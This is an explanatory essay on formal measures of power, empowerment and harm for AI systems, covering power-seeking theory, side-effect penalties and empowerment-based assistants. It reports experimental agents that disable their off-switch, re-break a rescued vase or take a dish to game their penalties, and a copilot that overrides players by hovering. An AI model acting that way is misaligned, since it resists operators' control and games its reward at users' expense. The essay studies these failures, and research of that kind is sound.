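- *OPEN and NOISY.* For any lottery in NOISY, OPEN lets the agent shift a little probability from any room to any other. Every agent with a preference among the rooms therefore chooses OPEN, and will take some risk to get it. If it values one room at 1 and everything else at 0, it would accept up to a 30 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

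Tarsney argues that survival, information and all-purpose resources such as money roughly fit these patterns. But most real choices open some options and close others, which makes the number of options a less reliable guide to what an agent will prefer. In his example, one action leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other offers a choice between two lotteries, both of which make outcome 1 less likely and outcome 2 more likely. Despite the extra choice, an agent will prefer the second action only if it likes outcome 2 better than outcome 1, so a random agent is equally likely to take either action.

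Some options cannot be ranked without knowing more about the agent's goals. Suppose an agent can have room 3 for certain or toss a coin between rooms 1 and 2. If exactly one room is good for each agent, two thirds of random agents should toss the coin. If exactly one is bad, two thirds should take room 3. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover every such choice. He finds power-seeking easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any lottery over outcomes, so it would have every option available in any other position.

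The theory is therefore more informative about systems close to total control than about ordinary assistants. Tarsney defends only the claim that power is useful for most goals, and says he is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, so he and Thorstad disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither settles how much other people would lose if a system gained power, which depends on whether they and the system need the same things.

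### When one agent's gain costs another

A person and an AI system are in the four-room hall together. The system chooses first and always gets its favourite room, so its average value is 0.80. The person's average value depends on whether the two must share a room and on how their goals are related. If their goals are opposite, a room worth v to the person is worth 1 − v to the system.

| Arrangement | Person's average with identical goals | With unrelated goals | With opposite goals |
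|---|---|---|---|
| Both must use the room the system picks | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| The system occupies a room and the person picks from the other three | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Both can use any room without getting in each other's way | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

These figures follow from the fact that four random values, ranked from best to worst, average 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20.

When the system and the person share a room and have opposite goals, their values always add up to 1, so one can gain only what the other loses. Economists call this a *constant-sum* situation. Suppose a lottery decides which of them picks the room. Each extra 10 percentage points in the system's chance of picking raises the system's value by 0.06 and lowers the person's by the same amount.

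When two agents share a room and have identical goals, better control helps both. If the doors fail as often as in NOISY, each agent averages 0.68. Repairing the doors raises both averages to 0.80.

When two agents each need a separate room, the loss is greatest if their goals are identical. If an assistant has exactly the same taste in meeting rooms as a colleague and chooses first, she ends up 0.20 worse off, but if its taste is the opposite of hers, she loses nothing. Giving a system human-like wants would therefore not stop it from taking what people need. For that, it would have to want the person to get a good room.

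The person who scores 0.80 because the system shares their goals also has no influence on the room. If the system's goals became the opposite of theirs, their average would fall to 0.20, even though neither the doors nor the person's influence had changed. Average attainable value can therefore be high for someone who depends entirely on a system's goals staying as they are.

Even in a constant-sum situation, one side can lose power without the other gaining any. Suppose a person wants to take a break unobserved in one of two rooms, and a monitoring system can watch only one room at a time. The person scores 1 if unobserved, and the system scores 1 if it sees them. At first the system always watches room 1, while the person picks a room at random. The person could score 1 every time by always choosing room 2, but the system can average only 1/2 whatever it does, so the two attainable values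 add up to 1.5. If the system starts picking rooms at random too, the highest average the person can attain falls to 1/2, while the system's stays at 1/2.

Now the system starts switching between the rooms at random. The person can no longer average more than 1/2, and the most the system could achieve is still 1/2.

Each side could achieve at least what it gets, and what the two sides get adds up to a constant. The most that each side could achieve therefore adds up to at least that constant. The two totals are equal only when neither side could do better by changing its policy. While a system makes mistakes that people could exploit, people have more power than one would expect from the constant alone. They lose this extra power when the system improves.

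### Influence in both directions

Similar questions arise when we measure influence in bits. Directed information, the version of mutual information for agents that react over time, separates a person's influence on her surroundings from their influence on her. Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that the two always add up to the total mutual information:

$$I(A_{1:T};O_{1:T})=I(A_{1:T}\to O_{1:T})+I(O_{1:T}\hookrightarrow A_{1:T})$$

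Here A stands for her actions and O for what she observes. In each step she acts before she observes, and the hooked arrow means an observation can influence only later actions. This equation is usually called a *conservation law*, though the total can change.

Suppose a colleague asks the scheduling assistant for a morning or afternoon slot on three days:

| Day | What she requests | What she gets |
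|---|---|---|
| 1 | A slot chosen by coin toss | A random slot |
| 2 | The slot she got on day 1 | A random slot |
| 3 | A slot chosen by coin toss | The slot she requested |

Her requests and her slots share 2 bits of mutual information. One bit runs from the slot on day 1 to her request on day 2, and the other from her request on day 3 to the slot she gets that day. The law holds because we can go through the record in order and credit each connection to whichever side acted earlier.

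*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* extends the law to any chosen periods, so one could measure, for example, how January's requests affected March's schedule. The calculation accounts for earlier events, because something that happened in December might otherwise make the requests and the schedule look connected when the requests had no effect.

The paper also proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. These are effective values, meaning that they are measured for a particular agent in a particular environment and depend on how both behave. The proof relies on a symmetry between the two. An agent is a rule that turns the history so far into an action, and an environment is a rule that turns it into an observation. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" therefore exchanges the two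 definitions, and it also exchanges the formulas for plasticity and empowerment.

So nobody, however skilled, can influence an environment that doesn't respond to their actions. The person in OVERRIDDEN can't fix their situation by choosing doors more cleverly.

When two agents are each other's whole environment, the result applies to them directly. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's moves, Alice's influence on Bob equals his plasticity towards her. A player with more chips can make a wider range of bets, which raises that player's possible influence and the other's possible plasticity.

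There is also a limit on how much influence an agent can exert and receive over the same periods:

$$\text{effective empowerment}+\text{plasticity}\le\min\left(T_O\log_2|O|,\;T_A\log_2|A|\right)$$

T is the number of observations or actions in the period, and |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions. (The paper's own formula counts one step too few. For a single step it would give a limit of zero, although a person in OPEN has 2 bits.)

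In the three-day example, the limit is 3 bits and the colleague's total is 2. Suppose the assistant now gives her on day 2 the slot she asked for on day 1. Her influence rises to 2 bits, while the assistant's influence on her stays at 1. The total is now at the limit, so any further influence for one side must reduce the other's. When she copies yesterday's slot, her request contains nothing new from her, so it can't also count as her own influence.

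Plasticity and empowerment can both be zero, and both can rise while their total is below the limit. But an agent that maximises one may lose the other completely. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* reports preliminary tests of an algorithm that maximises plasticity. In a world with two states and two actions, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In another test, the agent could enter a room where it could move freely or one where every action led to a random place. It chose the random room, though most people would presumably choose the other. Its observations there were less predictable and could therefore influence its actions more.

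### What this means for people who live with AI systems

A person's environment includes colleagues, buildings and the weather as well as any AI system, so the mirror result concerns her influence on all of these together. If an assistant stops responding to her, her influence falls by as much as her surroundings as a whole become less responsive. The fall may be small if her colleagues still listen to her, or large if they now act only through the assistant.

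The system's environment also contains much more than one person. The system can become more empowered without affecting her, for example by learning to run a warehouse, so subtracting its empowerment from hers doesn't measure her loss. It may also gain influence over her by replacing someone else's, as when she starts asking it for advice instead of asking her manager. Her total plasticity could then stay the same even though the source of the influence changed.

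One also cannot always divide her plasticity among the sources. Suppose she goes to room 1 when the assistant and a colleague give the same advice, and to room 2 when they disagree. If both give random advice, an observer needs to know what both of them said to predict where she will go.

The limit on the total probably matters little in everyday life. A person sees and does so many different things in a day that there is usually room for more influence in both directions. The limit matters more when people can act only through a narrow interface, such as a form with two boxes.

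Plasticity can also be zero when a system has greatly changed someone's behaviour. In any environment without randomness, every agent has zero plasticity, because its observations follow entirely from its own earlier actions. If an assistant always gives everyone the same advice and everyone follows it, the formula measures no influence on them. To detect the effect, a researcher would have to vary the advice at random and see whether people's behaviour changed with it.

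A positive score doesn't prove harm either. In the hall described earlier, a coin decides which of two doors leads to room 1, and a screen shows the result. A person who always wants room 1 reads the screen and picks the correct door. The screen has 1 bit of influence on her, and her effective empowerment is zero, because she ends up in room 1 however the coin lands. Someone who ignores the screen and picks a door at random has no plasticity and 1 bit of effective empowerment, but if he also wants room 1, he gets there only half the time.

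## From a lower score to a finding of harm

A lower score alone does not show that anyone has done harm. Suppose every door in a firm's building worked a year ago. The firm has since installed an AI system, and people now get into the room they choose 70 percent of the time. To conclude that the system harmed them, the firm needs a measure of what they lost, a reference case for what they would otherwise have had, and evidence that the system caused the difference. If the locks were wearing out anyway, the doors might have failed half the time without the system, in which case the system has made people freer.

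### Compared with what?

Suppose the hall starts with four open rooms, and the landlord bricks up room 4 for reasons of his own. One night the AI system locks room 3. It also controls the door of a storeroom that has always been locked, though people would find it useful. Two rooms are open today, and the size of the loss depends on the reference case:

| Reference case | Rooms open in that case | Loss today |
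|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 4 | 2 |
| The system never does anything | 3 | 1 |
| The system does nothing today | 2 | 0 |
| The system locks or unlocks each of its four doors by tossing a coin | 2 on average | 0 |
| The system opens every door it can | 4 | 2 |

The starting state is the easiest to observe, but it makes the system responsible for the landlord's wall. It also causes trouble in training. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) reduce an agent's reward whenever its world departs from a reference case. One of their tests is a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer eats, the starting state can't be restored, so when that state was the reference case, the agent took the dish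 off the belt under either of the two main penalties they tested.

Comparing with a system that never acts solves this problem, because the customer would have eaten anyway, but it creates another. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase that was about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the reference case. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

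"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous once people rely on a system. Suppose the firm dismissed its caretakers when it installed the system. If the system now stopped working, every door would stay shut, so even LOCKED seems to give people two extra rooms. But if the firm had never installed it, the caretakers would still be opening all four. The more people depend on a system, the better it looks compared with switching it off, so this comparison is a poor way to detect the loss of skill and standing described earlier.

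*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The system in the hall then receives only one penalty for locking room 3, on the night it does so. An agent that saves the vase also receives only one penalty, and gains nothing by breaking the vase afterwards. Because some effects take time, the comparison must also include what would happen later in both cases. For example, an agent that puts a vase on the belt does no visible damage until the vase reaches the end.

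This comparison fails when doing nothing is disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. At any moment, a driver who does nothing will crash, and the crash would spill any coffee in the car, so an agent that spills the coffee is not penalized. Continuing to follow the road would be a better reference case, but such a case has to be defined separately for each task.

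Comparing a system with one that acts at random shows what the system's competence adds. The random system is a bad standard for what people are owed, since it can do a great deal of damage. In the table, the random system locks two doors on average, so the real system appears to have taken nothing by comparison.

The best available policy is a very high standard for judging harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses an example from the philosophical literature in which Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would have been happier with them, but most people would say that Alice failed to benefit him rather than harmed him. If we judged harm by comparing what people did with the best they could have done, nearly everyone would be harming nearly everyone else all the time.

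Yet people can do harm by omission. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, she harms him by keeping them. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction between a doctor who fails to give the standard treatment and a passer-by who has no duty to treat the patient. The reference case depends on what the person was supposed to do. Whether the system in the hall harms people by leaving the storeroom locked therefore depends on whether opening it is part of its job, and nobody can determine that by looking at the doors.

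### Penalties for lost options

Krakovna and colleagues call their measure of loss *relative reachability*:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the state in the reference case, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. If time doesn't matter, R is the highest probability the agent can achieve of ever reaching x. Otherwise, R shrinks a little with every step needed to get there. The formula averages over all states, and the agent's reward falls by β times the result.

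We apply the formula to the person in the hall, with OPEN as the reference case and only the four rooms as states. In LOCKED, the values for two of the four rooms fall from 1 to 0, a loss of 0.5. In NOISY, all four values fall from 1 to 0.7, a loss of 0.3, and in OVERRIDDEN the loss is 0.75. Each loss is the fraction missing from Côté's graded count.

The formula adds up only the falls, so a new option can't make up for a lost one. If a system locked room 3 and opened a new room 5, the person could still enter the same number of rooms and their empowerment would stay the same, but relative reachability over the five rooms would show a loss of 0.2. Krakovna and colleagues give this as one reason not to penalise falls in empowerment, since an agent could destroy something and avoid the penalty by making another state reachable.

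A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can still get back to the reference case. Krakovna and colleagues tested this penalty in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box permanently into a corner, or take a slightly longer path and push it aside. It can't exactly undo either push, because it ends up on the other side of the box. The simpler penalty is therefore at its maximum either way, and the agent took the short path. The relative reachability penalty is larger for the corner push because that push makes many more arrangements impossible. With this penalty, the agent took the longer path almost every time.

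However, the researchers chose β separately for each penalty and each world. They tried eight values and kept the one that did best on a score that the agent never saw and that included the side effect. Someone who deploys a system in a real office has no such score. If they could list the side effects in advance, they would not need one. The experiments show that a suitable β exists in these worlds, but not that a designer could find it.

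*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent pays for changing how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

R is the reward for the task, Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a now, and ∅ means doing nothing. The multiplier λ sets how cautious the agent is. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every Q_i drops to zero, so the fraction equals 1 and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ. That is 0.33 when λ is 0.67, but it is negative when λ is above 1, so the agent never finishes the task.

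The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains as well as losses. If its operators are about to switch it off, an agent that disables the switch keeps its ability to pursue every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Turner and colleagues tested this in one of five small grid worlds. In the others, the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, put a rescued vase back on its belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone.

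| Agent | Worlds in which it behaved as intended | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 of 5 | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | 3 of 5 | Off-switch, vase |
| Attainable utility, losses only | 4 of 5 | Off-switch |
| Attainable utility, gains and losses | 5 of 5 | None |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it penalised gains and compared each action with doing nothing at that moment. The choice of comparison and the way gains are treated therefore seem to matter more here than whether the method measures states or goals. The agent that passed all five tests also had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead, while a version that learned without such a model disabled the off-switch.

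Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can discourage an agent from making improvements. A system that permanently removed the landlord's wall would be penalised for every goal that the extra room made attainable.

### Whether the penalties scale

The exact version of relative reachability compares every state with every other, so a world with a million states has a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact version isn't practical beyond grid worlds and suggest using a sample of representative states.

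Attainable utility needs only one estimate per auxiliary goal. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried it in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of coloured cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns points for building or removing certain cells, and a hidden score records how much it disturbs the green ones. The researchers used a single auxiliary goal and trained a neural network to compress the game screen into one number, which served as the goal's reward.

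| Task | Side effects, as a share of the same agent's without the penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These reductions are real, and the researchers adjusted the settings on only one of the four tasks. But they tested the agents on the levels used in training, and side effects tended to increase when the agents had to learn more levels. A crude penalty for changing anything left the green cells more intact in two of the tasks, though the agent earned less reward. In the last task, where the world changes by itself, the agent with the crude penalty usually earned no reward.

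Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one. This surprised the researchers, since more goals had helped in the small grid worlds. It also raises doubts about why the method works, because adding goals should help if the method protects the right goal by protecting many random ones. The researchers suggest that the penalty may partly act as a hint that speeds up learning, and that goals based on more complicated summaries of the screen are harder to learn.

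For agents built on language models, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces attainable values with the scores that a panel of overseers gives each action. Its penalty therefore no longer measures lost options.

### Whose options the penalties protect

Both formulas measure the AI system's own options. R(s; x) is how easily the system can reach a state, and Q_i is what it could achieve. The hope, as Turner (2022) describes it in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, is that an agent that remains able to pursue random goals should also remain able to pursue the correct one once its designers have worked out what that is. He adds that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

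Other people benefit when they and the system need the same things intact. An agent that breaks a machine or injures a worker can no longer bring about any state with a working machine or a healthy worker, and this loss counts against it. This is why the agent in the grid world walked around the person, although its reward had no term for people.

The protection disappears when the system can undo something that people can't. Suppose the system can shut door 3 either by welding it or with an electronic bolt that it can reopen in one step. The person in the hall can't open the door in either case. If the system welds the door, it loses every goal that involves an open room 3, which is a large loss. If it uses the bolt, it loses almost nothing, because a door that an agent can reopen in one step hardly affects its POWER if the agent is patient.

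A scheduling assistant that reserves a room can release it again at any time, so these penalties would hardly discourage it from taking every slot. In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues say that their method neither assumes nor models another agent. Penalising gains helps against a system that takes a large and lasting advantage at once, but a system that already has control gains little by using it, so the penalty would be small.

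The designer could instead put the person's attainable values into the formula, but would then need to know what the person can do and how everyone else will respond. This is much harder to learn than what the system itself can do.

### Who caused the loss, and whether it hurt

The penalties measure lost ability, whereas Richens and colleagues define harm by what happens to a person's welfare. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 percent, so a system that considers only outcomes can't distinguish between them. Treatment 1 harms nobody, but half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so treatment 2 harms 10 percent of patients.

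Leaving out background circumstances, their formula for *counterfactual harm* is

$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,y^*)-U(a,y)\}$$

The system took action a, and the outcome was y. The default action ā is used for comparison, y* is an outcome that might have followed from it, and U is the person's welfare. To calculate the harm, we take how much better off the person would have been under each possible y*, count it as zero if they would have been worse off, weight it by the probability of y* given what actually happened, and add up the results. A matching formula gives the benefit, and the expected benefit minus the expected harm always equals the change in expected welfare. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1, so both raise expected welfare by 0.3.

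A system can then maximise welfare minus a multiple of the harm, which differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, an assistant manages Alice's investment. It can raise or lower her stake, cancel the investment, or make a trade that is certain to earn her an extra $10. A risk-averse assistant never makes the trade. It changes the stake or cancels the investment, because its objective counts market fluctuations as if the assistant had caused them. An assistant penalised only for the harm it causes never lowers her expected return.

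In the hall, suppose that getting the room one wants is worth 1, any other result is worth 0, and OPEN is the default. Ann wants room 1 and Ben wants room 3. In LOCKED, Ann enters room 1 as she would have anyway, so her harm is 0, although she has lost half her options. Ben does not get room 3, so his harm is 1. In OVERRIDDEN, Ann has no influence at all, but the formula still gives a harm of 0 the one time in four that the system happens to send her to room 1.

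Welfare can include freedom. If Ann minds losing rooms she would never enter, U can depend on how many rooms are open, and the formula will show a harm. But someone has to decide how much each unused room is worth to her, which is the weight that Sher's mathematics does not determine.

The causal link is hardest to establish when several systems compete. Suppose one meeting slot is left. Assistant A takes it, but if A had not, assistant B would have taken it a moment later. The colleague would have had no slot even without A, so under the formula A did not harm her. B did nothing, so it did not harm her either, even though she has lost the slot. If fifty assistants compete for the slots, the formula can give the same result for all fifty.

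Richens and colleagues discuss the same problem using an example with two thieves. They solve it by holding the other party's behaviour fixed. B did not take the slot, so we ask what would have happened if A had left it and B had still not taken it. The colleague would have got it, so A directly harmed her.

This answer is sometimes wrong. Suppose someone is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't save him, shoots Bob to spare him the torture. If we hold the torturer's behaviour fixed, Alice harmed Bob. If we let it vary, she spared him something worse, and most people would agree. A thief who takes $1 from Bob, and so prevents another thief from taking $2, fits the same causal model, but most people would say that the first thief harmed Bob. Richens and colleagues conclude that one must choose the comparison to suit the question.

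*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default level of welfare, which someone still has to choose. In simple cases, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and another action would have left them better off.

Richens and colleagues object that the rival definition finds harm where there is none. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The rival definition blames the officer because the rescue would have worked if the second sharpshooter had not fired, and in fact he didn't. But Richens and colleagues use the same reasoning with the thieves, and they reject it here only because it seems to answer the wrong question. Both definitions depend on such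 judgments, and theirs at least requires the user to state them.

Their formula also requires a causal model of what would have happened, which outcome figures alone cannot provide. They had one for the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on earlier trials, but few offices have a comparable model for their meeting rooms. In the aripiprazole model, a dose below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the improvement in symptoms by only 2 percent.

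### When the measures disagree

Even after we settle the reference case and the cause, whether we find harm can depend on which measure we use. The table lists the scores for the five halls. To calculate POWER, we give each room an independent random value between 0 and 1.

| Case | Rooms that can still occur | Graded option count | Empowerment in bits | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
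| LOCKED | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| NOISY | 4 | 2.8 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| OVERRIDDEN | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| PERMITTED | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |

The ranking of LOCKED and NOISY depends on the measure. Suppose a firm replaces LOCKED, which keeps two rooms locked, with NOISY, which opens all four but sometimes sends people to the wrong one. The option count rises by 40 percent, but people's influence falls by 36 percent, so the firm and its critics can each truthfully cite a figure that supports their side. POWER barely changes, and it also falls if nearly every room suits nearly everyone. Because each side can pick a measure after seeing the results, anyone who wants to be believed should choose the measure and the reference case beforehand.

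The graded count, empowerment and POWER all rank OPEN above LOCKED and NOISY, and OVERRIDDEN last. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that someone has lost freedom when a system makes their options less available or less reliable and gives nothing in return. The conclusion is more doubtful when the system takes away one kind of freedom and gives another, as most useful systems do. None of the measures distinguishes PERMITTED from OPEN.

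### Losses that may be justified

Suppose a small child can get to ten places in a house, and a fence at the top of the staircase reduces this to nine. Without the fence, there is a 0.1 percent chance each day of a fall that would confine the child to one place. After one day, the child without a fence can get to 9.99 places on average, so the fence looks like a loss. That average falls below nine after about four months and to about 7.2 after a year, so the fence looks like a gain if the comparison is made at four months or later.

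By the same count, the care robot would not be justified in stopping a patient from getting out of bed if the worst a fall could do is confine the patient to bed, because the robot is already doing that. If a fall could be fatal, the result depends on how likely a fatal fall is, so an exaggerated estimate of the risk could justify almost any confinement.

Other restrictions protect someone else. An employee with a master key may be able to lock three colleagues out of two rooms each. Taking the key away removes some of her options and protects six of theirs. An AI system that refuses to explain how to build a nuclear weapon also leaves the person who asked with fewer options, but hardly anyone would call that a harm. In both cases the restricted person's score falls, as it should, because they have lost options. We can't judge from that score alone whether other people's gain justifies the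 loss.

People also give up choices voluntarily. If the colleague tells her assistant to pick her meeting slots, her effective empowerment over them drops to zero, but she still has 1 bit of empowerment as long as she can take the decision back. If taking it back is slow or difficult, that is a better sign of harm than how often she delegates. But that difficulty is sometimes intended. Someone with an addiction may ask a pharmacist to refuse them later, and the arrangement works only if they can't cancel it during a craving. By contrast, a programmer who delegates freely may find two years later that she can no longer judge the code, though she never chose to make the delegation permanent.

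Deciding whether a fence is justified requires predicting the falls it would prevent, and a capable AI system may do this better than the people it restricts. There is a reasonable case for letting it decide. A child doesn't know what the fence is for, so if we calculated the child's options from the child's own beliefs, the fence would seem only to reduce them. Adults also often benefit from protections they don't fully understand. Few could explain exactly how a socket keeps their fingers away from a live wire, but they are safer because an engineer worked it out.

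The argument against this is that knowing more about the world isn't enough. Empowerment and POWER both assume that people use their options in the best possible way. Someone who did that would avoid the stairs whenever they were dangerous, so closing the stairs could raise either score only if people could fall no matter what they did. In the calculation with the ten places, the fence comes out ahead only because the child is predicted to make a mistake. A system that protects people from their mistakes must therefore decide which of their choices are mistakes. A mountaineer takes a much greater risk than most children on a staircase, and a system that treated the climb as a mistake would prevent it. Telling mistakes apart from unusual wishes is already a large part of the problem of aligning AI with human interests.

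Supporters can reply that parents put up fences without a theory of rationality. This seems right for stairs and sockets, where nearly everyone agrees with the restriction once they understand the danger. The reply is less convincing when informed adults still object, because a restriction also prevents people from finding out whether it was needed. If nobody can use the stairs, nobody falls, whether or not the stairs were dangerous. In those cases, the system could report the risk it predicts and let the people affected decide. They could then compare its predictions with what happens to those who take the stairs.

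## Assistants that serve one person and constrain another

The side-effect penalties of Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues protect an AI system's own options. Other researchers have built assistants whose goal is to give a person more options or more influence. Such an assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants, because someone who can bring about more outcomes is more likely to be able to achieve the one they want. This approach has worked in several simulated worlds and in a computer game with real players. But nearly all of these tests had one person to help and nobody else whose interests counted.

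### Robots that make room for people

Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. A robot can follow them only if it can tell what counts as harm, which even lawyers dispute. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes replacing each law with a quantity measured in bits. Self-preservation becomes the robot's own empowerment, which drops to zero if the robot breaks, and protection becomes the person's empowerment. Obedience becomes *transfer empowerment*, which measures how much the person's actions could influence what the robot perceives. It is high when the robot stays within reach and reacts predictably.

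In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam bars a person's way but does not affect the robot. They calculated the person's empowerment for every position the robot could take. It was highest where the robot's body would block the beam and let the person through, and low where the robot would be right beside the person and in the way. The calculation did not specify that lasers were bad or that the person wanted to get past. The result is a map of scores, not a test of a working robot, but it shows how one formula can reward a robot both for removing an obstacle and for staying out of the person's way.

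To calculate the person's empowerment, the robot must know what the person can do and perceive, and must choose how far ahead to look. Salge and Polani point out that a robot with a short horizon might stop someone from falling into a pit but would get many long-term choices wrong. Environmental laws, for example, prevent later damage by restricting what people may do now, but such a robot would count only the restriction.

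They also describe a dungeon game in which Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues had a companion character maximize a mixture of its own empowerment and the player's. When two enemies threaten both of them in one scene, the companion gets itself out of danger and then shoots the enemies, although nobody programmed it to fight. The formula doesn't include the enemies' empowerment, so their loss of control doesn't count against the companion. That hardly matters in a dungeon game, but an assistant using the same formula around people would also disregard the empowerment of anyone other than the person it serves, such as a nurse or a colleague.

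Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added the person's empowerment to an assistant's ordinary reward:

$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the person. The original reward covers matters such as avoiding collisions, and c is the weight on the person's empowerment.

### Guessing the goal instead

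The main alternative is the *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant share one reward function but only the person knows it. The assistant does well only if the person gets what they want, so it has a reason to infer their goal from their actions.

Suppose the system in the hall can keep only two of the four doors open, and the person is equally likely to want any of the rooms. Every pair of doors gives the person 1 bit of empowerment, so a system that maximises empowerment has no reason to prefer one pair to another, and the room the person wants is open half the time. Now suppose the system can watch the person's first step. People who want room 1 or 2 step to the left 90 percent of the time, and people who want room 3 or 4 do so 10 percent of the time. When the person steps left, Bayes' rule gives

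$$P(\text{room 1 or 2}\mid\text{left})=\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1}=0.9$$

After the person takes one step left, the system infers that they want room 1 or 2, so it opens those doors and shuts the other two. It is right nine times out of ten. Inference helps a great deal, but someone who wanted room 3 and stepped left to pick up a coat now can't get there. If the designers forgot to list room 4 among the possible goals, the system will never open door 4 on purpose.

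Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid world where heavy blocks trap a simulated person and only the assistant can move them. The results below give the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, followed by the average number of steps in those trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
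| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from all possible cells | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Goal inference worked best when the list of goals was short and correct. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on the goal itself. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant got no further evidence and never discovered its mistake. The assistant that maximised empowerment always succeeded, but in the centre it took nearly twice as many steps as the one with a short, correct list.

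Du and colleagues then tested the idea on 20 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could change the player's commands but could not see the flags. One copilot earned rewards for successful landings, and the other also earned a bonus for keeping the craft controllable. Each player played 50 games with each copilot. They landed successfully 17 percent of the time with the first and 33 percent with the second. They also rated their control over the craft higher with the second copilot (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

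If Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, it defeated its purpose, because the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft in the air can still land anywhere, but landing removes those options, so the copilot scored well on the bonus by never letting the player land.

### From counting choices to measuring influence

Empowerment is slow to calculate, so *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) uses simpler quantities that an assistant can estimate by watching. The assistant helps another agent, the *leader*, by maximising either the number of states the leader can reach in n steps or the entropy of the states where the leader ends up.

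The entropy is only the first term of mutual information. It leaves out the second, which subtracts the uncertainty that remains once we know the person's action. If the person in the hall picks every available door equally often, the entropy of the room is 2 bits in OPEN and 1 bit in LOCKED, but also 2 bits in NOISY and OVERRIDDEN. A building whose faulty locks sent people to random rooms would therefore get the maximum score. Franzmeyer and colleagues partly solve this by counting only the variety that remains once the helper's own actions are known. That lowers OVERRIDDEN to zero if the helper picks the rooms, but random effects from other sources still count as choice. Du and colleagues' stand-in in Lunar Lander, the spread of the craft's positions after ten random continuations, has a similar weakness because it doesn't depend on who steered.

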